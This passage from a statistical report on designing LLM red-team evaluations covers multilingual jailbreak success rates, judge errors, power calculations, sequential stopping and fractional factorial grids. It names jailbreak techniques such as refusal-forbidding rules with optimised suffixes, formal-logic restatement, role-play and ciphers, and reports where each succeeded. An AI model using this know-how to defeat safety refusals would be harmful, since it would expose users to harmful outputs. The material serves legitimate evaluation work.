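Every way of running fewer cells relies on using results from some cells to predict others, and interactions limit how well that works. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2025) is the largest crossed test of attack, model and language described so far in this report. It tested six models in ten languages on 720 requests, 200 from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench. Each model received every request unmodified and under two attacks. One attack restates the request in formal logic, and the other adds rules that forbid refusal and a suffix that the attack's inventors had optimised against GPT-4o. That makes 6 × 10 × 3 = 180 combinations, or 129,600 responses if each combination has one response per request.

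The paper groups the languages by how much training text exists for them and concludes that high-resource languages are safer under plain requests but relatively more vulnerable to attacks. The HarmBench rates, averaged over the six models, support the first claim more clearly than the second.

| Request | High-resource (English, Spanish, German, Chinese) | Medium-resource (Arabic, Turkish, Korean) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu) |
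|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Logic attack | 52% | 51% | 37% |
| Rule-based attack | 62% | 66% | 64% |

The order reverses under the logic attack, perhaps because the models have to understand the disguised request before they can comply with it. The three groups differ little under the rule-based attack.

That near-equality is an average over models that behave in opposite ways. The rule-based attack succeeded on 99.5% of requests against Qwen2.5-14B in English and 71% in Telugu. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it never succeeded in English but succeeded on 47.5% of requests in Swahili. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. The AdvBench requests gave a similar contrast (2.9% and 92.5%), so the particular choice of requests does not explain the difference. But plain requests to GPT-4o succeeded between 3% and 8% of the time in all ten languages, so an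 evaluator who had piloted languages with only those would have concluded that language hardly matters.

Splitting the variance among the study's published HarmBench rates shows how general the problem is. The second column leaves out the plain requests because counting "no attack" as one of the three attack levels inflates the effect of attack.

| Source of differences between cells | All 180 cells | The 120 cells with an attack |
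|---|---|---|
| Attack | 40% | 9% |
| Model | 26% | 48% |
| Language | 1% | 4% |
| Attack-by-model | 13% | 16% |
| Attack-by-language | 5% | 2% |
| Model-by-language | 5% | 15% |
| All three together | 9% | 7% |

Language alone accounts for 1% of the variance, but the interactions that involve language account for 19%. Sampling error from using only 200 requests can explain less than one percentage point of the three-way interaction's share. If the evaluator knew the average effect of every attack, model and language exactly, and predicted each cell by adding them up, her typical error would still be about 18 percentage points. Her predictions would show fairly well which regions of the grid are dangerous, but they would be poor estimates for individual cells.

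The six models include two pairs from the same families, and two attacks are too few to represent 30. The shares could differ in another grid, which is a reason to run a pilot on that grid.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on how the evaluator measures their effects. Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 4 on every model. On a model with a 1% success rate, the odds go from 1/99 to 4/99, and the rate rises to 3.9%. On a model with a 30% rate, the odds go from 0.43 to 1.71, and the rate rises to 63%. The attack seems to interact strongly with the model when its effect is measured in percentage points, since it adds 3 points in one case and 33 in the other, but there is no interaction on the odds scale.

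Percentage points better measure how many more harmful responses people will receive. A multiplier of the odds often carries over better from one cell to another, and it never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. However, no change of scale can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. For example, the rule-based attack did better in Bengali than in Turkish against GPT-4o (82% and 5%) but worse against Llama-3.1-8B (72.5% and 90.5%).

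Two studies that used mixed-effects regressions on the odds scale show that some differences between target models depend on the scale and others don't. Ford and colleagues found that switching from English to Mexican Spanish lowered the attack success rate by 18.5 percentage points for Pixtral Large and 6.9 for GPT-5. The two effects are much closer on the odds scale, at 0.46 and 0.57 times the English odds. For Qwen Omni, the odds rose by about a fifth, so the effect is in the opposite direction on either scale.

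The attack mattered too. In English, role-play had about 3.2 times the odds of success of adding noise to the prompt. In Spanish it had only about 1.5 times the odds, and that result was compatible with no advantage. But harmful images did better in Spanish than in English, relative to text embedded in an image. A different panel rated each language, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of the raters, but a general difference in leniency between the panels would not favour one kind of attack.

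The earlier study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), tested the previous generation of models on the same 363 pairs of prompts, in English only, and collected 47,408 ratings. Text-only prompts did slightly better overall than prompts with an image, but the reverse was true for Qwen VL Plus. For GPT-4o the gap was large, at 30.1% for text and 8.4% with an image. When Ford and colleagues repeated the test on its successor, GPT-5, they found 17.7% and 18.6%. An interaction found in a pilot can therefore disappear in a new version of the model, so the evaluator should repeat at least part of the pilot when a model changes.

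In the study by Ford and colleagues, the choice of prompt explained more variance than the choice of model. A prompt one standard deviation more effective than average had 5.7 times the average odds of success, while a one-standard-deviation difference across the four models' estimates multiplied the odds by about 2.8. An evaluator who gives different prompts to different models can therefore easily mistake a difference between prompts for one between models. Sending the same prompts to every model avoids this.

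### When weak judging looks like an effect of language

Most judge models handle English better than Amharic or Yoruba, so their error rates can change with the language even if the target's behaviour does not. Suppose the true success rate is 20% in two languages. In the first, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and mislabels 5% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 22%. In the second, it correctly labels 60% of successes and mislabels 25% of failures, which gives 32%. The evaluator would report a 10-point difference between the languages when there is none. If the judge mislabelled only 5% of failures in the second language but still missed 40% of successes, the measured rate would be 16%, and the second language would look safer than the first.

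*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li et al., 2026) measured this problem in African languages. Three native speakers per language labelled a total of 1,500 responses in six languages as successful attacks, refusals or "deflected", meaning the model neither refused nor did what the prompt asked, often because it had not understood. A GPT-4.1 judge matched the majority label on 79.8% of responses in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. Two newer judges reached 62.6% and 60.1% in Amharic, so replacing the judge helped only a little.

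The third label, deflection, changes the conclusion about language. Across 16 models, the GPT-4.1 judge put the average success rate at 15.8% in English and 17.2% in the African languages. Refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7%, and deflected responses rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. If the judge had counted everything except a refusal as a success, the rates would have been 21.9% and 37.3%, a gap of 15 points instead of 1.4. Most of that gap would have come from confused responses. The judge disagreed with native speakers so often that even the direction of the 1.4-point difference is uncertain.

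A model can also look safe because it does not understand the request. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, had native speakers score six models' responses in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The attack success rate against Qwen3-32B fell from 13% in English to 1% in Yoruba, but the model understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1%. The rate against GPT-4o Mini rose from 18% to 41%, and a weak automated judge cannot explain the rise because people scored the responses. Qwen's 1% attack success rate is the relevant figure for someone attacking the current model in Yoruba, but it is weak evidence about a later version that understands the language better.

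The ten-language study used GPT-4o as its judge and discarded responses the judge labelled invalid. Native speakers checked 100 responses per language, and agreement was 0.86 in English and 0.70 in Bengali (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). The authors had not yet found anyone to check Swahili. Errors of that size cannot plausibly produce the gap between 5% and 82% on GPT-4o, but they could easily produce the four-point difference between language groups under the rule-based attack.

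### A pilot for the running example

With a budget of 20,000 target calls, the evaluator could pilot four attacks on three models in four languages, with 15 requests and two seeds in each cell. That is 4 × 3 × 4 × 15 × 2 = 1,440 calls, or 7% of the budget. She should choose attacks, models and languages that differ as much as possible, for example a fixed template, a translation, a multi-turn attack and a plain request, in English, Turkish, Bengali and Swahili. She should test every combination, since the GPT-4o results show what a pilot that varies one factor at a time can miss.

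All the judges can score the same stored responses, so they need no further calls to the target. Three judges and two wordings make 8,640 judgments. She also needs native speakers to label perhaps 60 responses per language, including both responses the judges passed and responses they flagged. Labeling only flagged responses would reveal false alarms but not successful attacks the judges missed. With 60 labels, she can estimate a judge's accuracy to within about 10 points, which is enough to detect a judge that fails in one language but not to correct small differences.

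A pilot this small estimates variances only roughly. With three judges, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges runs from about half the estimate to six times it, if judge effects follow a normal distribution. Ranking the sources of variance is usually easier than estimating their sizes. In Messing's simulations, the projections identified the most useful design change every time under his standard assumptions. In a separate check, a small sample led to the same broad advice as a run eight times larger.

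Each cell has only 30 responses from 15 requests, so the pilot can detect a 50-point interaction in a single cell but not a 10-point one. It also leaves 26 of the 30 attacks untested. If the four attacks in the pilot show little interaction with language, she has some reason to test the others in fewer languages, but one of them could still behave like the rule-based attack on GPT-4o. She should therefore use part of the main budget to check untested attacks in the languages where she expects no surprises.

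## How many runs a comparison needs, and when to stop

After a pilot of 1,440 calls, the evaluator in the running example has 18,560 left. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 10% of attempts against one model and 5% against another. If she makes 20 attempts on each, there is about a 39% chance that the attack succeeds no more often against the first model than against the second. She needs to know how many attempts would show which model is more vulnerable, and whether she can stop sooner if the answer is already clear.

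### Power and sample size

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a difference in either direction and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent attempts needed on each model is about

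n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of a depends on the accepted rate of false alarms. At 5%, it is 1.96 for a two-sided test and 1.645 for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The value of b depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. The square brackets contain the variance of one attempt on each model.

For rates of 10% and 5%, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the brackets come to 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. This gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432 attempts per model at 80% power. The 95% power that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends would take 715. Smaller differences take many more attempts. Telling 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 per model, even at 80% power. The evaluator should therefore plan for the smallest difference that would change her decision, not the difference she saw in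 the pilot, which is too noisy to use.

At 432 attempts per model, testing one attack in one language on all six models takes 2,592 calls. Her remaining budget would cover seven of the 360 combinations of attack and language, so for most of the grid she can only compare models on averages over many cells.

### Repeated seeds and shared requests

The formula assumes independent attempts. Five responses to the same request are not independent, because a request that gets through once is likely to get through again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if responses to the same request are no more alike than responses to different requests, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m responses per request, the evaluator has to multiply the number of attempts by the design effect:

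design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 5 seeds per request and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so she needs about 1,295 responses per model instead of 432. With the extra seeds, she needs only 259 requests, but three times as many target calls. At this correlation, 100 requests give at most as much information as 200 independent attempts, however many seeds she runs.

All this applies when the requests are a sample and the claim is about requests in general. If she wants to compare the models on just her own 100 requests, differences between requests no longer add to the uncertainty. With the same correlation of 0.5 and equal numbers of seeds per request, she would need only about 216 responses per model.

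Repeated runs of the same task can be very highly correlated. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on models that edit code, ran each task 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, 13 runs of a task carry barely more information than one. The experiment's power depended mostly on its number of tasks, which was 36. For one model, a change of wording seemed to raise correctness by 27.6 percentage points, but the test had 80% power only for effects of at least 34.9 points, and the result was inconclusive.

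Requests built from the same template can also be correlated with one another. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which would make AdvBench's 520 prompts about as informative as 153 independent prompts. Reports often omit the data needed for this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Kaur points out that readers can calculate a rate per prompt from this (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not a rate per response, because the card did not give the number of harmful responses.

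Sending the same requests to both models works in the evaluator's favour. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, and when both models face the same ones, much of that variation cancels. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the adjusted formula. If r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same request, the term in square brackets falls by

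2r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The table shows how this affects the comparison of 10% with 5% when the claim is about requests in general, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between seeds and 0.3 between models.

| Design | Requests per model | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests for each model, 1 seed | 432 | 432 |
| Different requests for each model, 5 seeds | 259 | 1,295 |
| Same requests for both models, 1 seed | 309 | 309 |
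| Same requests for both models, 5 seeds | 136 | 680 |

Using one seed per request needs the fewest target calls, while using five is useful if good requests are scarce. To analyse either paired design, she can average each model's results on each request and use the difference between the two averages as her data, with one number per request. This accounts for both the pairing and the repeated seeds.

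Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). These were ordinary questions with right answers, and the reduction could differ for attacks. But Ford and colleagues found that the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model, which suggests that pairing would help there too. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 leaderboard gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. One gap in the study, 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, was just significant by the usual test, but reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about twice as many questions.

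### The power of existing safety suites

Kaur applied the same kind of calculation to eight published safety suites. For each suite, Kaur calculated the power of a one-sided 5% test, meaning its chance of detecting a difference between a model that causes harm on 1% of prompts and one that does so half as often. Power is 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts). Across the eight suites, it ranges from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts).

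Kaur's figure for 80% power agrees with the formula above. For a one-sided test, (1.645 + 0.84)² is about 6.18, the bracketed terms add up to 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model.

The audit's results depend on an assumed harm rate, and it uses only the number of prompts from each suite. If the first model caused harm on 8% of prompts, about 433 prompts would be enough to detect a halving, and Kaur finds that half of the suites have enough power at that rate. The calculation also treats the two models' results as independent, although developers normally give both models the same prompts. If the results have a correlation of 0.3 between models, the audit's original requirement of 3,679 prompts falls to about 2,640, still more than any of the eight suites contains. Prompts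 that share templates would raise the requirement again.

### Testing many differences at once

Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally robust and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, she would have about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. If she repeated this for each of the 360 combinations of attack and language, she would run 5,400 tests and could expect 270 false alarms.

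The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 15 pairs, a difference counts only if its p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no difference) is below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, and Holm's never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's.

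The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than k × 0.05/15, where k is its rank. She reports that difference and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. With Holm's method she reports one difference, because 0.004 is above 0.05/14. With Benjamini-Hochberg she reports four, because 0.012 is below 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133 and 0.03 is above 5 × 0.05/15 = 0.0167, as are the remaining p-values above their thresholds.

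Holm's method is the better choice for a published ranking, and Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a search. Suppose 100 cells in a grid of 2,160 really are unusual. Testing each cell at the 5% level with 80% power would flag about 80 of them, along with about 103 false positives. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, about one in ten flagged cells would be a false positive, but the search would miss more of the unusual cells.

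A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the tester made, including those she leaves out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, therefore applies the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all pairs by default, to keep users from correcting only for the ones that look interesting.

Correcting for many tests also requires more calls, though the number of calls grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Telling a 10% rate from a 5% rate takes about 432 independent attempts per model without correction, 784 with Bonferroni's threshold for 15 pairs, and 1,416 with the threshold for 2,160 comparisons. Each comparison needs that many attempts, so naming a few main comparisons in advance still saves far more calls than any choice of correction.

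### Looking at the results before the end

These sample sizes assume that the number of runs is fixed in advance. If one model is much weaker than expected, the evaluator will want to stop early and use the remaining calls elsewhere. But she cannot safely decide when to stop by watching an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

An ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only at a single sample size chosen in advance. If a tester recalculates the interval after every batch and stops as soon as it excludes zero, each look adds another chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm is certain if testing can continue forever. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) simulated 10,000 tests of two equally good systems, stopping whenever the lower end of the interval rose above zero, which would wrongly suggest that the first system was better. This happened in 16.38% of the tests, compared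 with the 2.5% expected from a single planned look.

One remedy is to plan a few looks at the results and use a stricter threshold at each. Clinical trials have done this since the 1970s. Under Pocock's rule with five equally spaced looks, a trial stops if the p-value is below about 0.016 at any of them, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each response, with at most a 5% chance that any of them excludes the true rate. The evaluator can therefore check the results as often as she likes and stop for any reason, without planning the checks in advance.

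Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the usual way to construct a confidence sequence. For each possible failure rate, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate, at odds that are fair if the rate is the true one. If the odds are fair, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The evaluator therefore rejects a rate if the gambler betting against it reaches $20. The confidence sequence consists of all the rates not yet rejected.

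For a failure rate, the simplest version spreads the gambler's bets evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After k harmful responses in n attempts, his fortune against a rate m is

1 / [(n + 1) × P(k; n, m)]

where P(k; n, m) is the binomial probability of exactly k harmful responses in n attempts if the true rate is m. The evaluator keeps every m for which this probability is above 0.05/(n + 1).

Suppose 30 of the first 300 responses are harmful. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of exactly 30 would be 0.000156. This is below 0.05/301 = 0.000166, so the tester can reject 5%. Repeating the calculation for other rates gives an interval from just over 5% to about 17%. An ordinary interval for a test planned to stop at 300 would run from about 7% to 14%. The first interval is wider because it allows her to stop at any time. The calculation assumes that responses are independent and that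 each has the same chance of being harmful, so she should draw a request at random for each response.

This sequence loses more precision, compared with a fixed-length test, when there are no failures. After 299 clean responses, it allows failure rates up to 2.9%, whereas a test with a planned length of 299 rules out rates of 1% or more. The tester can narrow the gap by putting more of the bets on low rates, provided she chooses the bets before the test starts. If the bets average a rate of 1%, the limit after 299 clean responses is about 1.5%.

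She also needs to decide what happens if the calls run out first. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) sorts inputs into those whose failure rate is certified as acceptable, those whose rate is too high, and those left undecided. The "undecided" category is also useful in red teaming, because it keeps an unfinished test from counting as a pass. However, the paper's stated guarantee does not follow from its formula. The formula divides the permitted error among successive doublings of the sample, but after four doublings the shares add up to more than the total.

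### How much early stopping saves

The reported savings are large, but each study measures a different kind of saving. *CELEUS* (2026) builds a confidence sequence while choosing which items to evaluate next, with help from predictions about the unevaluated items. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than earlier methods. However, it first collects the target model's outputs on every item, so it reduces only the number of labels or judgments needed. That would help an evaluator who depends on human raters, but it would not reduce the number of target calls in the running example.

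Elaborate rules for choosing questions may not help much. Hsu and Shekhar used simulated benchmarks to compare several rules for picking the next question. No rule was best throughout, and picking at random was often competitive. The more elaborate rules did worst when they gave some questions a very small chance of selection, or when the new model differed from the older models used to make the predictions.

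*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian method developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The method starts from a prior (a distribution of plausible rates before the test) and updates it as results arrive. It stops testing an item or a group of items once the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrow enough or has nearly stopped shrinking. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it removed 57% to 97% of the trials, and the final scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail scores, which most red teaming uses, it removed 59% to 84% of the trials.

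These trials are calls to the model, which are what the evaluator needs to save. But the experiment compared each shortened run with the full run it came from, so it shows that stopping early rarely changed the score, but not that the intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, and red teamers often care about much lower rates. Pilditch's software stops more cautiously when the estimated rate is below 1%, but none of the nine settings triggered that safeguard.

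The largest saving in runs comes from estimating only the overall average instead of a separate result for each category of test. Hait replayed public results for two language models on 57 school and university subjects, drawing questions until one model was clearly better. A stratified design, which kept a separate confidence sequence for every subject, needed a median of 30,385 questions. A pooled design, which kept one sequence for the average over subjects, needed 305. The saving was between 98.7% and 99.0% for three ways of weighting the subjects. Changing how the stratified design divided questions among subjects saved at most 27.5%.

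Hait warns against treating 99% as typical. The two models were about 10 points apart, and the stratified design was deliberately cautious, so other methods can beat it when only the average matters. The pooled design also gives no reliable result for any single subject. Still, the same choice arises in a red-team grid. An evaluator who wants to know which model is weaker on average should use one sequence for the average difference. If she also wants a guarantee for each of the 360 combinations of attack and language, she will need 360 sequences.

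A test that allows early stopping can also need more runs than a fixed test. In one of Hait's simulations, a conventional test needed about 403 paired evaluations for 80% power, while the pooled sequence stopped at a median of 965. The two methods give different guarantees, and the conventional figure assumes that the tester knew the size of the difference and the variances in advance. If she can estimate these well, a fixed test is probably the better choice. A sequence is most useful when the difference might be much larger than the one she planned for.

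### Does Bayesian inference depend on the stopping rule?

Pilditch justifies repeated looks at the data by the stopping rule principle, which holds that the conclusions from a set of data should not depend on why the tester stopped collecting it. Suppose two evaluators each record 3 harmful responses in 20 attempts. One planned to make 20 attempts, and the other planned to continue until the third harmful response. Both test whether the true rate could be 30% or more. The first gets a p-value of 0.107 and the second gets 0.046, so only the second can reject a rate of 30% or more at the 5% level. The same results give different p-values because a p-value also depends on what other results were possible, which depends on the plan.

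A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion in both cases. For any rate m, the probability of the data is a constant times m³(1 − m)¹⁷. The constant is 1,140 under the first plan and 171 under the second, but it cancels when comparing one rate with another. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives a similar example from physics. It also reports that the statistician L. J. Savage first heard the principle in 1952 and thought it "patently wrong", but later became one of its best-known defenders. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that even undisclosed early stopping does no harm if researchers report a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities of the data under two hypotheses.

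Calling the interval Bayesian does not remove the false alarms in Hait's simulation. With a flat prior and a few hundred responses, a 95% credible interval is almost the same as an ordinary 95% confidence interval. If the evaluator stops as soon as it excludes zero, she will be wrong about as often as with the ordinary interval when the true difference is zero. Bayesians reply that a flat prior treats a difference of exactly zero as vanishingly unlikely, and that the intervals are right 95% of the time over differences drawn from the prior. Frequentists want a limit on errors whatever the true difference is. The dispute is largely about which guarantee matters, and the Bayesian one depends on how well the prior describes the true differences.

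de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested this by simulation. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the reported odds were accurate even if they stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1. They then fixed the effect at a single plausible value. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and much too favourable, on average, with early stopping.

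They argue that most priors in use are conventions that nobody believes. One common default for a success rate, Jeffreys' prior, makes a rate within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as likely as one between 0.49 and 0.51. When they asked several Bayesians who used this prior whether they would bet on that basis, most said no. The standard recipe for Jeffreys' prior also gives different priors for different stopping rules, so the conclusions of a Bayesian who follows it depend on the stopping rule after all.

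The principle also requires that the decision to stop depend only on the recorded data. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule informative if it depends on the unknown rate in some other way. This could easily happen in red teaming. If a provider suspends the evaluator's account because its own filter detected harmful responses that her judge missed, the suspension is itself evidence about the model. Pilditch's method also assumes that the items in a group are interchangeable and that the evaluator runs them in random order. If she runs the most successful attacks first, stopping early will make the average success rate look too high.

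The two schools agree when a Bayes factor tests against a single fixed value, which de Heide and Grünwald note controls false alarms under any stopping rule. The gambler's fortune described above is such a Bayes factor, with the spread of his bets as the prior. A poor prior widens the resulting confidence sequence but does not invalidate it, so the sequence is the safer basis for a published claim. Pilditch's rule uses fewer calls, so it is better for deciding where the next ones should go. Before relying on the rule, the evaluator can simulate tests with the true rate fixed at values such as 0.5%, 5% and 50%, and count how often the final interval misses the true rate.

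## Running a balanced fraction of the grid

If the evaluator studied each factor in a separate experiment, she would need 432 attempts on each side of every comparison to tell a 10% success rate from a 5% rate. A factorial design changes several factors at once, so every comparison can use the same responses. A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that each level of one factor still appears equally often with each level of every other factor.

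### Five settings in eight runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to study five factors, each with two levels, which she codes as − and +. The attack is role-play (−) or a cipher (+), and the model is model 1 (−) or model 2 (+). The conversation has one turn (−) or several (+), the language is English (−) or Bengali (+), and a protective system prompt is absent (−) or present (+). The full grid has 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

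To run only eight, she writes out the eight combinations of attack, model and turns, and sets the other two factors by multiplying signs:

language = attack × model; system prompt = attack × turns

Two equal signs multiply to + and two different signs to −. The success rates in the last column are invented.

| Run | Attack | Model | Turns | Language | System prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
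| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | 60% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 10% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | 10% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | 60% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | 60% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 10% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | 10% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | 60% |

The main effect of a factor is the average of its four + runs minus the average of its four − runs. With 100 calls per run, the design uses 800 calls, and each main effect compares 400 responses with the other 400. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline would have required six cells of 400, or 2,400 calls, for the same precision.

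Running only a balanced fraction of the grid can make one effect look like another. In the invented data, role-play works on model 1, the cipher works on model 2, and nothing else affects the outcome. Yet the Bengali runs average 60% and the English runs 10%, so language seems to add 50 points. Attack and model each seem to have no effect, because both levels of each average 35%. The language column is identical to the product of the attack and model columns, so the main effect of language is aliased with the attack-by-model interaction. Repeating the same runs would make the 50-point estimate more precise but would not separate the two effects.

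Reversals like this do happen: Mousetrap and MML changed places between GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Resolution

An evaluator can work out all the aliases before running anything. Any column multiplied by itself gives + in every row, so language = attack × model also implies model = attack × language and attack = model × language. The product attack × model × language is therefore + in all eight runs. The resolution of a design is the smallest number of factors whose product is constant across all runs. It is written in Roman numerals, so the eight-run design has resolution III.

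| Resolution | Main effects | Two-factor interactions |
|---|---|---|
| III | Aliased with two-factor interactions | Aliased with main effects, and sometimes with each other |
| IV | Separate from two-factor interactions | Aliased with each other |
| V | Separate from two-factor interactions | Separate from each other, but aliased with three-factor interactions |

With 16 runs, the evaluator can reach resolution V. She writes out all 16 combinations of attack, model, turns and language, then sets the system prompt to the product of the other four. The 16 results give an overall average and 15 comparisons, one for each of the five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. Each main effect is now aliased only with a four-factor interaction. The attack-by-model interaction is aliased with the three-factor interaction of turns, language and system prompt, which she must assume is small.

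*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this half fraction to test five changes to the design and training of a small language model, with two seeds for each of the 16 combinations. An experimenter who tested one change at a time would have recommended the attention gate, because it lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 on its own. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised the error by a negligible 0.002.

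Another comparison in Sengupta's study came out at 0.011 with one seed and 0.014 with the other, well above the noise. The effect could come from the interaction of two of the changes, the interaction of the other three, or both. Repeating the runs showed that there was an effect, but couldn't show which interaction caused it.

### Adding runs to separate two effects

If the eight-run design gives a suspicious result, the evaluator can run its mirror image, in which every sign is reversed. Reversing both attack and model leaves their product unchanged, while language changes sign. In the invented example, Bengali would appear 50 points safer than English in the mirror runs. Averaging the two halves' estimates of the language effect gives a main effect of zero, and half the difference between them gives an attack-by-model interaction of 50 points. The combined 16 runs have resolution IV.

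She can also add single cells to the fraction. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent in eight of their 16 combinations, at resolution IV. The combination that the main effects predicted to be best was not among the eight, so the researchers ran it separately. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used a 16-run half fraction only to pick out main effects, then studied interactions in a follow-up experiment with fewer factors.

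### 360 cells instead of 2,160

The same idea works for factors with many levels. In the running example, the evaluator can number the attacks 1 to 30, the languages 1 to 12 and the models 0 to 5, and test each pair of attack and language on one model only:

model = (attack + language) mod 6

"Mod 6" means the remainder after division by 6. Attack 7 in language 4 goes to model 5, because 7 + 4 = 11 and 11 leaves a remainder of 5. The rule selects 30 × 12 = 360 cells, a sixth of the grid. With the whole budget of 20,000 calls, she can make 55 calls in each cell (19,800 in total). After the pilot, she has enough calls left for 51 per cell, but the round budget is easier to follow.

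| Estimate | Cells | Calls | Mixed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for one model | 60 | 3,300 | Attack-by-language interaction |
| Average for one language | 30 | 1,650 | Attack-by-model interaction |
| Average for one attack | 12 | 660 | Language-by-model interaction |
| One model in one language | 5 | 275 | The choice of five attacks |
| One attack on one model | 2 | 110 | The choice of two languages |
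| One attack in one language | 1 | 55 | The choice of model |

Statisticians call such a plan an orthogonal array. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review, defines an array of strength t as one in which any t columns contain every combination of their levels equally often. The 360-cell plan has strength two. Each attack runs on each model in two languages, each language is used on each model with five attacks, and each attack runs in each language once. Strength two corresponds to resolution III, so the average effects are still mixed with interactions.

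The mixing is milder than in the eight-run design because it averages over many pairs. If the interactions are as large as in the ten-language study from the pilot discussion and fall at random over the cells, the untested cells would add a typical error of roughly 1.5 percentage points to a model's average, 2.5 to a language's and 3 to an attack's. She should shuffle the attacks, languages and models before numbering them to make the assumption of randomness plausible.

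She may want to make a few exceptions to the shuffle. Languages 1 and 7 are tested with the same pairs of attack and model, because adding 6 does not change the remainder. The attack-by-model interaction therefore does not affect a comparison between them. Languages 1 and 2 have no such pairs in common. If the contrast between English and Bengali matters most to her, she should number them six apart. Attacks whose numbers differ by a multiple of 6 are likewise tested with the same pairs of language and model. No two models share a pair of attack and language, so every comparison between models depends partly on which pairs each received.

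The requests also need balancing. For each attack, she can split the list of 100 requests between the two cells on each model, using ten of them twice to make up the 110 calls. Each attack is then run on each model with the whole list, so all six models are tested on the same requests.

For estimating averages, this plan is no better than making nine calls in every one of the 2,160 cells. That thin grid gives each model 3,240 calls, almost as many as the fraction, and doesn't mix effects together. The fraction is better when each cell takes a fixed amount of work, such as tuning the attack or hiring native speakers to check the judge. It is also better when the tester needs to know about single cells. With 55 calls instead of nine, the chance of missing an attack that succeeds on 10% of attempts falls from 39% to 0.3%. But that only helps in cells she has run, and a failure confined to one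 cell has a five-in-six chance of falling outside the fraction.

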